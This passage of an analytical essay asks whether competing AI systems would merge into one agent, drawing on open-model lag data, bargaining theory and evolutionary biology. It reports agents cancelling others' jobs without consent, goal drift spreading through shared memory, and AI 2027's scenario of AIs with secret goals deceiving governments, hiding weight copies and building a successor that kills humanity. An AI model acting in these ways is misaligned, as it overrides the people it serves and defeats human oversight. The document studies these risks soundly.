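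Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay for models whose weights anyone can download. For each one, he found when a publicly available private model first achieved the same score on a common index. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95 days, Amazon's Ergo 175 days, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, 64 days. By 3 December 2026, the best open model was 93 days behind. The delay has gone up and down, with no clear sign that it is getting longer.

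Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index, compared with three months in an earlier estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a larger gap in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* estimates the gap at 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with secret questions and 4 to 6 on public ones, which suggests that public scores make the followers look closer than they are. It also dates the smallest gap to January 2025, so the leaders may have pulled further ahead since then.

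Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives contrary figures, though Mozilla promotes open models. Closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, but this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

Overall, this is evidence against a large and lasting difference in growth rates. It is weaker evidence about what would happen without imitation, because followers can learn from the leaders' published methods and model outputs. A leader that kept its best model private might pull further ahead, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they have not released.

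A fixed lead matters more when progress is faster. If capability doubles every six months, a three-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every week, the same lead amounts to thirteen doublings and makes the leader about 8,000 times as capable. Those who expect one AI to win a race usually imagine something like the second case, in which AI systems improve themselves.

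Millidge thinks the returns to self-improvement are probably diminishing, because each equal reduction in a model's errors has required multiplying the resources used for training. He treats computer chips as a possible exception, since their power has grown exponentially for decades without, as far as he knows, a matching growth in effort. But chips also show diminishing returns. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling transistor density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

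Millidge also points out that training a new model commonly takes three to six months, so a developer with a short lead would complete only one or two rounds of improvement before its rivals began theirs. He allows that an AI might learn new skills without retraining, which would make each round much faster. If it can't, he expects rivals to stay close enough to the leader to form a coalition against it.

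## Merging through copying and through bargains

Natural selection took many generations to turn single cells into multicellular bodies, because it worked only where related cells stayed together and cheating cells kept losing out. AI systems might become unified faster in two ways. One agent could copy itself until its copies crowd out all the others, or rivals could agree to replace themselves with a single agent that serves them all.

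### Copies that sacrifice themselves

The argument about copying comes from Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which is about emulations, human minds running as software. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if each member is ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims.

Such readiness to be deleted would be worth a lot of money. People work much better when they are rested and interested, so an emulation's operator could save its state at its most productive moment, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on any job that takes less than about an hour. The operator could also try different training methods on thousands or millions of copies, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and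 delete the rest. Members of a superorganism would consent to deletion, whereas emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would want to escape.

Shulman mentions several kinds of human mind that might agree to this. Some people think they would survive as long as a near-identical copy did. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Even a selfish mind has a reason to make its copies loyal to each other. If A is about to create B and C and cares equally about both, A will usually do best if B and C care equally about each other.

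Competition would then favour the groups with this loyalty. Operators would keep adding copies as long as each earned more than it cost to run, so wages would fall to the price of computing power. Suppose an hour on a suitable computer costs $10 and an ordinary emulation earns $10 in that time. A superorganism whose members produce twice as much can pay up to $20 for the same hour. As it grows, it bids up the price until ordinary emulations can no longer cover their running costs. A country could ban superorganisms, but Shulman points out that its economy might then fall far behind those of its rivals.

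Superorganisms would also have an advantage in war. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attackers. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism could replace its losses as soon as it had built new hardware, so it would be much more willing to attack.

Shulman thought all this made a singleton easier to form, which could be good or bad. A government could fill its army, police and civil service with copies of one saved mind, and replace each copy with a fresh one before its opinions could change. It could assign one copy to watch every resident. Such a government might enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. A singleton could also prevent the unchecked competition that Bostrom feared.

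Copies could also help separate powers make agreements. Two states that distrusted each other, each run by copies of a different mind, could set up joint inspection teams with members from both. Any member could raise the alarm on its own. The teams would be allowed to send only short, public messages, and regular resets to a saved state would stop them from carrying secrets home. Shulman suggests that the same arrangement, extended to more superorganisms, could produce a global singleton without conquest.

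In a seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) extended the argument to intelligent software in general. Today's AI systems seem to meet one of his conditions easily, since companies routinely start and stop copies of a model. The condition that the copies share their aims is harder to meet.

### Same weights, different goals

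A saved emulation of a person keeps all of that person's loyalties, whereas a language model's weights mostly hold general dispositions, such as a tendency to help whoever is giving the instructions. The model gets its particular goal from those instructions, so two identical copies have opposing aims if their users are rivals.

Paliskara and colleagues ran experiments in which researchers shared a computing budget and each had a separate agent. All the agents in a team ran the same model. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled other researchers' jobs or cut them to nothing without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually completed more valuable work than other runs of the same scenario, so some of it may have been sensible triage. But the agents had not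 agreed to it, and the researchers whose jobs were cancelled or cut had no say.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, used the prisoner's dilemma to test whether models cooperate with systems like themselves. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When told nothing about the opponent, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. The researchers then told each model how similar its opponent was, from 0 to 100 per cent. Six models never cooperated at 0 and always cooperated at 100, switching completely somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a similarity of 80, its highest rate, and less often above that.

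The models that cooperated mostly did so out of self-interest. They reasoned that a similar opponent would probably make the same choice, so cooperating would pay better, and they seldom mentioned the good of the pair. This kind of cooperation also weakens in larger groups. Kundu and colleagues consider equilibria in which all *n* players use the same strategy, and each player expects every other to copy any change it makes with probability *b*. They prove that such an equilibrium falls short of the best common strategy by at most

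*R* × (1 − *b*^(*n* − 1))

where *R* is the gap between a player's best and worst possible payoffs. If *b* is 0.95, the shortfall is at most 5 per cent of *R* for two players, but the limit rises to 37 per cent for ten players and 92 per cent for fifty-one. For a large fleet of nearly identical agents, this general limit therefore guarantees almost nothing, although Kundu and colleagues also show that the shortfall disappears in games that meet a further mathematical condition. Exact copies avoid it without that condition, but they are rare, because they need the same weights, the same surrounding software and the same instructions.

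When copies do cooperate, it can be hard to tell why. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes a game in which group members pay into a shared fund and risk losing what they kept if the fund falls short. Most models paid roughly a fair share at every level of risk, including zero. Several correctly identified the better choice when the researchers asked them separately, but kept paying the same amount. A group that cooperates from habit looks the same as one pursuing a shared goal until circumstances change and the habit no longer serves that goal.

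Copies also come to behave differently as they gain experience. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents memories of a user's preferences, such as impatience or a concern about costs, and then tested them on tasks where those preferences did not apply. Across eight models, the rate of degraded choices was 0.38 to 0.83 with these memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. Two copies that had worked for different people would therefore tend to act differently, even on tasks unrelated to either person.

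Shulman's remedy, going back to a saved state, is easy to apply to AI, since an operator can start a new session. A partial reset may not be enough. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that models drifted away from their usual assistant persona during long coding sessions, and that condensing the session record did not reliably restore it. However, a full reset erases whatever the copy has learned. Shulman suggests saving a new state once a copy has learned something useful, but this would also save any drift, and every copy made from that state would start with it.

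*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a similar effect in an experiment where models ran a simulated business with instructions to maximise profit, under pressure to pursue something else. All but the small GPT-4o-mini kept to maximising profit for thirty steps. But when Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash took over from a GPT-4o-mini that had strayed, and could see its history, they strayed too. Agents that share a memory can therefore come to pursue the same goal, even if nobody gave it to them.

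One owner who controls the instructions and memories of a large fleet of AI copies could probably still keep the copies working together, but rival customers using the same model would have no reason to try.

### Why rivals might build a joint successor

Rivals with different goals could still unite by agreement. Discussions of this usually start with the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which asks why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys some of what they are fighting over.

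Suppose two AI systems, A and B, hold 60 and 40 units of resources. A war would destroy a quarter of the total, and the winner would take the remaining 75 units. If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, war would leave A with an average of 0.6 × 75 = 45 units and B with 0.4 × 75 = 30. Both therefore prefer any split that gives A more than 45 and B more than 30, including the current one.

| | Now | After A grows stronger |
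|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning | 60% | 80% |
| Value of war to A | 45 | 60 |
| Value of war to B | 30 | 15 |
| Shares for A that both prefer to war | 45 to 70 | 60 to 85 |

The range of acceptable splits is 25 units wide, the same amount the war would destroy. Fearon showed that such a range always exists if war destroys value, the sides can divide what they are fighting over, and neither is risk-seeking. So he had to explain why states sometimes fail to agree on a split within it.

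One explanation is private information. If A and B were each certain of winning, each would value war at 75, and no split of 100 units could satisfy both. They could share what they know, but each would gain by exaggerating its strength, and proving its real strength might destroy the advantage. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to win. AI systems might have the same difficulty. To prove that it could break into B's computers, A would have to show B the flaw it meant to use, which B could then repair.

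The other explanation is what Fearon calls a commitment problem. Suppose both sides know that A's chance of winning will soon rise to 80 per cent. B will then expect only 15 units from war, so A will be able to demand almost 85. A can promise today that B will keep its 40, but nothing will make A keep the promise once it is stronger. B can expect 30 from fighting now and perhaps little more than 15 from waiting. So B may attack, although A would much rather keep its 60 units than fight for an expected 45.

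B might attack even if it expected A to be fairly generous. If they split the gains from avoiding war equally after the shift, B would get 15 plus half of 25, or 27.5, which is less than the 30 it expects from attacking now. But if A's chance of winning were going to rise only to 75 per cent, the same rule would give B 31.25, and B would not attack. War is a risk when the shift in power is large compared with the cost of fighting.

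Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it fears the terms of a later peace, even if it does not fear a later attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. He thinks this problem made war more likely but did not cause it alone. Powell (2006) argued that one mechanism underlies Fearon's cases of preventive war, pre-emptive attack and disputes over strategic territory. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the reasoning to states racing to build superintelligence, where the expected shift in power could be far larger than any in 1914.

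Two AIs could remove the commitment problem by building a joint successor. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to an internet mailing list, compared two AIs with two companies that could either trade or merge. Companies that trade must keep bargaining and enforcing contracts, while a merged company must supervise its managers, and both are costly. AIs could avoid both problems by building a third AI to pursue an agreed combination of their goals, then giving it everything they owned. They would need to check its goals only while building it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what an existing AI was running.

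In the example, A and B would build a successor that permanently devotes 60 units to A's goals and 40 to B's. A's expected growth in strength would no longer matter, because A would no longer exist as a separate power. A would accept this if B would otherwise attack, since 60 is better than 45. If B could not foresee the shift or attack in time, A would do better to wait, so this route to unity requires the weaker side to be well informed and still dangerous.

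The successor's goals would also need careful design. Dai proposed that it pursue a weighted average of the original goals. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for A's goal and 0.4 for B's, and each unit of resources advances either goal by one point. Moving a unit from B's goal to A's always raises the average by 0.2, so the successor would spend all 100 units on A's goal. B would have to insist on a fixed division, or on a formula in which each extra unit spent on a goal counts for less than the one before. Soon afterwards, Dai (2008) described a related difficulty in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. Two AIs that are rational by the standard definition may refuse to merge into another rational AI, yet agree to merge into one that does not meet that definition.

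The best-known illustration is in AI 2027, a 2025 forecast written as a story. In one of its two endings, the United States and China each depend on a superintelligent AI that secretly has goals of its own. In 2029 the governments end their arms race by replacing both AIs with a successor, Consensus-1, which the two AIs designed together. The AIs preferred a deal to a fight, so Consensus-1 combines their goals, though the governments believe it wants both countries to flourish. The following year it kills nearly all of humanity.

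AI 2027 also explains how the two sides could carry out the swap without trusting each other. Each would gradually hand its computers over to the successor while the other watched. If one side backed out when the work was 30 per cent complete, it would have to fight that 30 per cent of its own infrastructure as well as all of its opponent's. In the example with 60 and 40 units, if we treat the units as fighting strength, A would then have 42 units against 58. But A would have the advantage until a sixth of the work was done, so the early stages would be the most dangerous for B.

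### What could block the bargain

The scheme depends on each side being able to check the successor's goals. The scenario assumes that by then the AIs know how to give a superintelligence exactly the goals they choose, which it describes as impossible today. No developer can yet read a model's goals from its weights, and a successor that behaved well in tests might still be hiding other goals. A rival that helped build it would have the same doubts as a human overseer and more reason to suspect sabotage.

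Hidden copies are a further obstacle, because a model's weights are a file and A could keep a spare. AI 2027 answers that once the successor runs most of A's infrastructure, the treaty will oblige it to hunt for secret data centres. A hidden copy without many chips would also be weak at first. But this safeguard works only after most of the swap is complete, and a small remnant of A could matter a great deal if AI systems could improve quickly.

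A later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), shows how disruptive the waiting period might be. Three AIs agree to divide the universe beyond Earth into shares of 50, 25 and 25 per cent, and design a successor, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal. It will run only on special chips that take nearly a year to make in sufficient numbers. For the first few months, governments have to shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and hope that less than 5 per cent remains undeclared. The data centres then reopen only gradually. Even when Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, the three AIs are only "fairly certain" that it has the goals they intended.

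The three AIs in this scenario also continue to exist, each with its own share, while Consensus-1 acts more like a government. If it could stop any of them from rebelling, it would be a singleton, but the AIs would not have fused. The scenario's author tried endings without such an enforcer but ran into problems, and wasn't sure whether they reflected a real feature of the world or a lack of imagination.

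Human owners might also refuse to let their AIs merge. In AI 2027 they agree because the AIs have deceived them. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that an AI that humans can shut down or alter seemingly could not merge with one they cannot. The combined agent would either answer to the humans, which the uncontrolled AI would reject, or not answer to them, which the owners should reject. But if merging makes AI systems more competitive, owners who keep control will be at a disadvantage.

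Owners can merge their companies without merging the AIs. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, one American company absorbs another, and the combined company adopts a single flagship model. The number of leading AIs falls by one, but only because the owners dropped the other company's model.

Rivals might also be able to make commitments without giving up their independence. Fearon notes that a rising power can prevent an attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, as European states sometimes did when they let others make matching gains. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. If each side could verify that the other's agents worked this way, the two could keep separate AIs and still trust each other's promises. This would require much the same kind of inspection as a merger, so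 progress in inspection that made merging possible would also reduce the need for it.

### Clever parts are hard to control

A fleet of copies and a joint successor would both have to govern many working parts. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) point to a trade-off between intelligent parts, which are more useful, and simple parts, which are easier to control. In major transitions the parts have usually become simpler. Mitochondria came to depend on genes in the cell nucleus, and the specialised castes of social insects have smaller brains. An inventive part can threaten the whole, as cancer does, and policing such parts takes a lot of resources.

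Evolution had few ways to make a part both capable and cooperative. AI designers may have more, since they can copy an agent that has proved reliable and reset it when it changes. If they could also verify its goals, they would have little reason to simplify it. If they could not, a cautious owner would have to choose between capable agents whose goals might drift and narrow agents, which would be more like the parts of an organism because they could not easily work alone.

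Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues see human culture as an exception to the pattern. Language and institutions let people specialise and cooperate without becoming simpler, and societies steer them with reputation, payment and punishment. But people also move freely between overlapping groups, and so far they have not formed a separate superorganism. AI agents that stayed as clever as their coordinators might end up organised in the same way.

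## How rare the transitions were

Competing AI systems could merge by copying or bargaining, but we can infer little from that about how often competitors merge. Evolution provides a long record of how often they do. Living things have competed for at least 3.5 billion years, the age of the oldest fossil cells, and have seldom fused into larger individuals.

### Counting the origins

As far as biologists know, the merger that led to the complex cell, between a host cell and the ancestor of mitochondria, succeeded only once. All animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus descend from one common ancestor. *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* (Kay, Spang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the timing from duplicated genes. The copies start out identical and then collect different mutations, so the differences between them indicate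 how long ago the duplication happened. Fossils help to calibrate the mutation rate, which varies between lineages. On this evidence, the merger had happened by about 2.2 billion years ago, at least 1.3 billion years after life began. The host's line had split from its closest known relatives more than half a billion years before the merger, and the host probably already had an internal skeleton and a nucleus when it merged. The last common ancestor of all living complex cells lived later, 1.8 to 1.67 billion years ago.

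Multicellular life evolved much more often, but estimates of how often vary widely. *What do we mean by multicellularity?* (Rose and Hammerschmidt) gives a range of 13 to 25 independent origins, while *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* (Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues, 2023) puts the number above 50. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* counts up to 45 origins if any lasting community of cells qualifies. For bodies with several levels of organisation, it counts at most 11, of which only animals and plants are undisputed.

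Estimates of how often multicellularity evolved differ mostly because people define the word differently. Rose and Hammerschmidt say the term covers several stages of one process. Cells first form groups. Some groups then begin to reproduce as groups, so natural selection can act on them as wholes. In a few of these, the cells lose the ability to live alone, and Rose and Hammerschmidt use the word "organism" only for this last stage. If every lineage that forms groups counts, multicellularity evolved at least 25 times. If the cells must also stay connected, communicate and cooperate, the count falls to one origin in animals, three in fungi and six in algae, plus several in bacteria.

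In *Ancient reproductive modes and criteria of multicellularity*, Gavrilov-Zimin (2023) requires a multicellular organism to grow from a single cell that does not feed or reproduce independently, and to reproduce only once it has many cells. This definition excludes slime moulds, whose cells live separately before they gather, but includes simple threads of algae or bacteria in which all the cells look much the same.

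The convergence argument compares AI systems to cells that can no longer live apart, so the low counts are the relevant ones. Pentz and colleagues find complex multicellular life in five lineages: plants, animals, fungi, red algae and brown algae. The dozens of other origins of multicellularity produced looser groups, more like alliances.

Insect colonies have a similar record. According to *Social complexity in bees is not sufficient to explain lack of reversions*, ants, termites, vespid wasps and the group of bees that includes honeybees all became social more than 65 million years ago and have stayed so. Sweat bees became social three times, about 20 to 22 million years ago, but their sociality has been less lasting. Rehan, Leys and Schwarz (2012), in *A Mid-Cretaceous Origin of Sociality in Xylocopine Bees*, studied a large subfamily whose ancestors already lived in small social groups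 roughly 100 million years ago. Workers that never breed evolved only twice in the subfamily, and they came to look different from queens only once. The researchers conclude that the barriers to such changes are "extremely high".

### What did not happen

Most lineages never went through any of these transitions. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould noted in *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994) that life was almost entirely single-celled for the first five-sixths of its recorded history. Bacteria still live in more kinds of environment than any other group, and one person's gut contains more *E. coli* cells than there have ever been humans.

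Their total mass is also large. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated how much carbon each group of organisms contains.

| Group | Carbon (billion tonnes) | Estimate could be wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 1.2 |
| Bacteria | 70 | 10 |
| Fungi | 12 | 3 |
| Archaea (single-celled microbes distinct from bacteria) | 7 | 13 |
| Protists (mostly single-celled organisms with a nucleus) | 4 | 4 |
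| Animals | 2 | 5 |

Bacteria outweigh animals by about 35 to 1, though both biomass estimates are so uncertain that the true ratio could be very different. Termites, which build some of the most integrated colonies, together weigh about as much as all humans and make up a fortieth of animal biomass.

A defender of the convergence argument could fairly reply that plants hold about 80 per cent of the carbon in living things, most of it in large bodies. An exact comparison with bacteria is hard, because about 70 per cent of plant mass is stems and trunks, mostly wood, and about 90 per cent of bacterial mass lies deep underground, where cells may take thousands of years to replace themselves. Without either, plants still lead bacteria by 150 to 9. *The sizes of life* reports that living matter is concentrated among the smallest organisms, which weigh about a million-billionth of a gram, and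 the largest, which weigh around ten tonnes, with much less in between. So large individuals have done very well in some places without removing the small ones. Plants also belong to about half a million species that compete for light and water.

Cooperation has also stopped short of fusion in many lineages. West and colleagues list nine cooperative groups that have not made a major transition. Seven fail both tests of a new individual, because their members can reproduce separately and have conflicting interests. These include slime moulds, biofilms (layers of bacteria that stick to a surface), and birds and mammals that help to raise others' young. Slime mould cells can live alone for many generations and gather only in harsh conditions, when they form a body that spreads their spores. The other two, social aphids and *Melipona* bees, each pass one test.

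Low conflict within a group is not enough for a major transition either. Some algal groups and some hover wasp colonies have almost no internal conflict, yet their members have not become dependent on one another. The copies in an AI fleet could likewise cooperate perfectly and never become dependent on one another.

### A narrow gate

One explanation for the small numbers is that fusion requires an unusual starting point, such as cells that stay together after dividing. All permanent multicellular life began that way, but this alone does not prove that the way a group forms determines whether it fuses. Groups that form by clumping have evolved more often on land, and groups that form by division more often in water, so the environment might explain the difference.

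Pentz and colleagues tested the cause directly in yeast. They altered one gene to produce "snowflake" yeast, whose daughter cells stay attached, and another to produce yeast whose separate cells clump together. They grew 20 populations of each for 24 weeks. After every 24 hours of growth, they kept the yeast that sank fastest, which favoured larger clusters.

The evolved yeast then competed with its ancestor. Snowflake yeast had gained 28 per cent in the sinking stage and about 6 per cent in the growth stage, so it had improved mainly as a group. In clumping yeast, selection had mostly produced faster-growing cells. It had gained 24 per cent in growth but only 3 per cent in sinking, too little to distinguish from chance. By itself it now sank twelve times as fast, but in competition its clumps picked up the ancestor's cells, so both kinds sank together and better clumping gave almost no advantage.

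That is good evidence that the early stages of a transition, at least, depend on how groups form. Lineages that form groups in the wrong way can compete and cooperate for a very long time without becoming individuals.

### Hard steps, or closed doors

The complex cell might be rare simply because the merger was extremely unlikely. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that human evolution depended on one or more "hard steps", events that would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. He started from the fact that humans appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, roughly halfway through the sun's life of about 10 billion years. If intelligent life usually arose quickly, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be a coincidence, because the two timescales are unrelated. But if it usually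 takes far longer, it will arise on only a few planets, and tend to arise late on those.

The chance of completing *n* equally hard steps by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*^*n*. Among planets where all the steps occur before the time limit *T*, the last one therefore occurs on average at

*T* × *n*/(*n* + 1)

In Carter's model, the last hard step is expected halfway through the habitable period if there is one step, and two-thirds of the way through if there are two. Carter proposed only one or two because humans arrived about halfway through the sun's life. Later models suggest that the Earth will stop supporting complex life in 1 to 1.9 billion years, long before the sun burns out. On that estimate, humans arrived 70 to 80 per cent of the way through, which fits two to four hard steps.

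Daniel Mills and colleagues challenge this argument in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They consider the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animal bodies and humans. These steps are fairly evenly spaced, about 0.84 billion years apart on average, as Carter's model predicts. But the main reason to think each step improbable is that it seems to have happened only once, and an event can look unique without being improbable.

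The first lineage to succeed may have shut out later ones. Bacteria evolved ways to live on light at least twice, using different pigments. One system is more efficient per unit of light and the other per unit of protein, so the two could coexist, but together they apparently kept a third from evolving. A lineage can also destroy the conditions in which it arose. Photosynthesis added oxygen to the air, which would now prevent life from starting as it first did.

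Other successful transitions may have left no trace. Biologists long thought that plastids had evolved directly from free-living bacteria only once, over a billion years ago, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired photosynthetic bacteria independently, 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, whereas the older lineage has more than half a million. If *Paulinella* had evolved and died out in the distant past, we would almost certainly not know about it. Other lineages of complex cells may also have arisen and died out, though W. Ford Doolittle and Austin Booth have called it "ecologically naive" to suppose that our ancestors drove them all to extinction.

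Conditions on Earth may also have caused much of the delay. Complex cells probably needed some oxygen, and the air first had a stable supply around 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, close to the date that Kay and colleagues give for the merger. The oceans stayed largely without oxygen for much longer, though, so the match is only suggestive. Mills and colleagues say they offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have refuted it.

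These explanations have different consequences for the convergence argument. If the merger was a fluke, competition did not make it likely. If many mergers happened and most of the results died out, fusion was easier than it looks, but it did not reliably help the merged organisms beat their rivals. If the first success shut out the rest, the first merged AI might also block later mergers, but a singleton needs much more control than that. The first complex cell did not stay one agent, because its descendants became millions of competing species, and bacteria survived alongside them.

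### A rising maximum without a drive

The largest and most complex individuals have become more complex over time, but random drift away from a minimum level of complexity could produce this trend even if nothing pushes life in that direction. Szathmáry mentions this as a null hypothesis. Gould called the minimum a "left wall" because the first cells arose next to it and new kinds could spread in only one direction.

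Suppose, as a simple model, that a thousand lineages start at the lowest level of complexity. At each step, a lineage is equally likely to move up or down one level, except that a lineage at the bottom stays there instead of moving down. After a hundred steps, the average lineage is between seven and eight levels up, and two or three have climbed thirty levels or more. After four hundred steps, these heights have roughly doubled. Throughout, the bottom remains the most common level. Someone who watched only the most complex lineages would see steady progress, although nothing in the model favours going up.

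Marcot and McShea (2007), in *Increasing hierarchical complexity throughout the history of life*, looked for a drive towards the formation of larger individuals. There have been too few major transitions for a statistical test, so they examined smaller changes, in which the parts of a group became more or less integrated. They used published family trees to compare how often integration had risen and fallen. Most of their tests could not rule out equal rates, and in several groups decreases were more common. The tests may have had too little data to detect a difference, but a strong drive towards integration should have been visible.

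Some kinds of complexity do seem to have increased for reasons other than chance. Gould cited early research that found no upward tendency in the complexity of mammal backbones. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* later rejected both a random walk and a steady long-term push as explanations for how those backbones evolved, and found that a few separate jumps explained it best. The general dispute remains open, according to *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* (2026). A more complex backbone does not reduce the number of competing animals, so this evidence bears only indirectly on fusion.

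The pace of past transitions does not clearly support further fusion either. *Three puzzles in hierarchical evolution* describes how new levels of organisation appeared at an increasing rate until early in the present eon, which began about 540 million years ago. After that, the trend may have slowed or even stopped.

### Counting only the successes

The list of transitions leaves out the competitors that never fused, but a rough calculation can include them. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a million single-celled lineages were alive at any time. Over 3.5 billion years, that makes 3,500 trillion lineage-years. Even with 50 origins of multicellular life, there was one for every 70 trillion lineage-years, about 5,000 times the age of the universe. All those lineages were competing throughout. (The million is invented, but a larger number would make the rate lower still.)

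An origin of multicellularity does not always show that grouping was an advantage. *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity* (2026) gives experimental evidence that cells could start to form groups as a by-product of selection for something else. The benefits of being in a group might come much later.

Fusion can be rare in each lineage and still be almost certain to happen in some lineage. This is probably why the list of successes is persuasive, but the convergence argument needs far more than one success. Suppose ten competitors each have an independent 50 per cent chance of joining a merger. The chance that at least one is willing to join is 99.9 per cent, while the chance that all ten are is 0.1 per cent. The second figure would be higher if each new member put more pressure on the others to join. The number of past transitions cannot show that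 AI competition works this way, so that would need separate evidence.

### Do the rates carry over to AI?

AI developers do not have to wait for rare mutations, so they could achieve in days what took evolution hundreds of millions of years. The yeast experiment gives some idea of the difference in speed. Researchers made cells stay together by disabling just one gene, and Pentz and colleagues report that clusters in earlier experiments grew up to 20,000 times larger over 600 rounds of selection, which takes less than two years at one round a day. Developers also do not need a single-cell bottleneck, because copies of one model are alike from the start, however they come together.

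This argument also supports the opposite conclusion, because people who can quickly try many arrangements can also quickly find out that merging doesn't help. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 260 arrangements of agents in a single study and found that a strong agent often did better alone than in a team. A software company can also license a competitor's model or imitate its methods while remaining separate, whereas the host cell gained its new energy supply by keeping another microbe inside it for two billion years.

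Evolution also had an enormous number of lineages in which an unlikely merger could happen, whereas only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI. With so few competitors, an event that is rare for each may never happen. But going from five competitors to one takes far fewer mergers than going from a million to one.

The first integrated AI system could also keep others from becoming established by spreading quickly, as an early photosynthetic microbe may have done. It would have to spread faster than its rivals could copy it. Public models with downloadable weights currently match the scores of the best private ones within a few months, so the first system would have to fill the available market sooner than that or keep its method secret.

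## Why competing species do not reduce to one

An AI system that spread faster than its rivals could copy it would displace them without merging with any. Ecologists have studied this kind of displacement for about a century, and their best-known principle seems to support the idea of a single winner.

In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, on the same supply of bacteria. Each did well alone, but when he grew them together, one died out within a few weeks. Ecologists generalised the result into the *competitive exclusion principle*, under which two species that need exactly the same resources cannot both last, because the one that uses them slightly better will eventually displace the other. The ecologist Garrett Hardin, who made the principle famous in 1960, defended it partly by analogy with business: "Any competitor knows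 that unrestrained competition will ultimately result in but one victor."

In nature, many competing species coexist. Simha, Pardo-De la Hoz and Carley (2022), in *Moving beyond the "Diversity Paradox"*, accept that the competitive exclusion principle is logically true but doubt that it is much use, since no two species have identical needs. They complain that it has led ecologists to treat exclusion as normal and every case of coexistence as a puzzle. In the recent experiments they surveyed, researchers concluded that on average only 41 per cent of the pairs tested could coexist stably, although many of the species were living side by side in the wild. They suspect that such tests leave out too much, because they measure few resources and compare species two at a time. Applying the principle to AI requires knowing how similar two competitors must be before one excludes the other.

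### How much overlap is too much

The standard model dates from the 1920s and bears the names of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. For two species with populations *N*₁ and *N*₂, it is

d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁(1 − α₁₁*N*₁ − α₁₂*N*₂)

d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*N*₂(1 − α₂₁*N*₁ − α₂₂*N*₂)

Here *r* is how fast a species grows when it has the habitat to itself, and each α measures how much one individual slows a species' growth. For example, α₁₁ is the effect of species 1 on itself, and α₂₁ is its effect on species 2.

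Suppose species 1 has the habitat to itself and its population has settled at 1/α₁₁. If a few members of species 2 arrive, they grow at the rate *r*₂(1 − α₂₁/α₁₁), which is positive only if α₂₁ is smaller than α₁₁. The newcomers can therefore spread if species 1 limits its own growth more than it limits theirs. If the same is true with the species reversed, each recovers whenever it becomes rare, and both persist.

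The ecologist Peter Chesson found a way to separate two things that are mixed together in the α's. As Chesson explains in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*,

α₂₁/α₁₁ = ρ × κ₁/κ₂

where ρ (rho) is niche overlap and κ (kappa) is a species' average fitness. Both species last if

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

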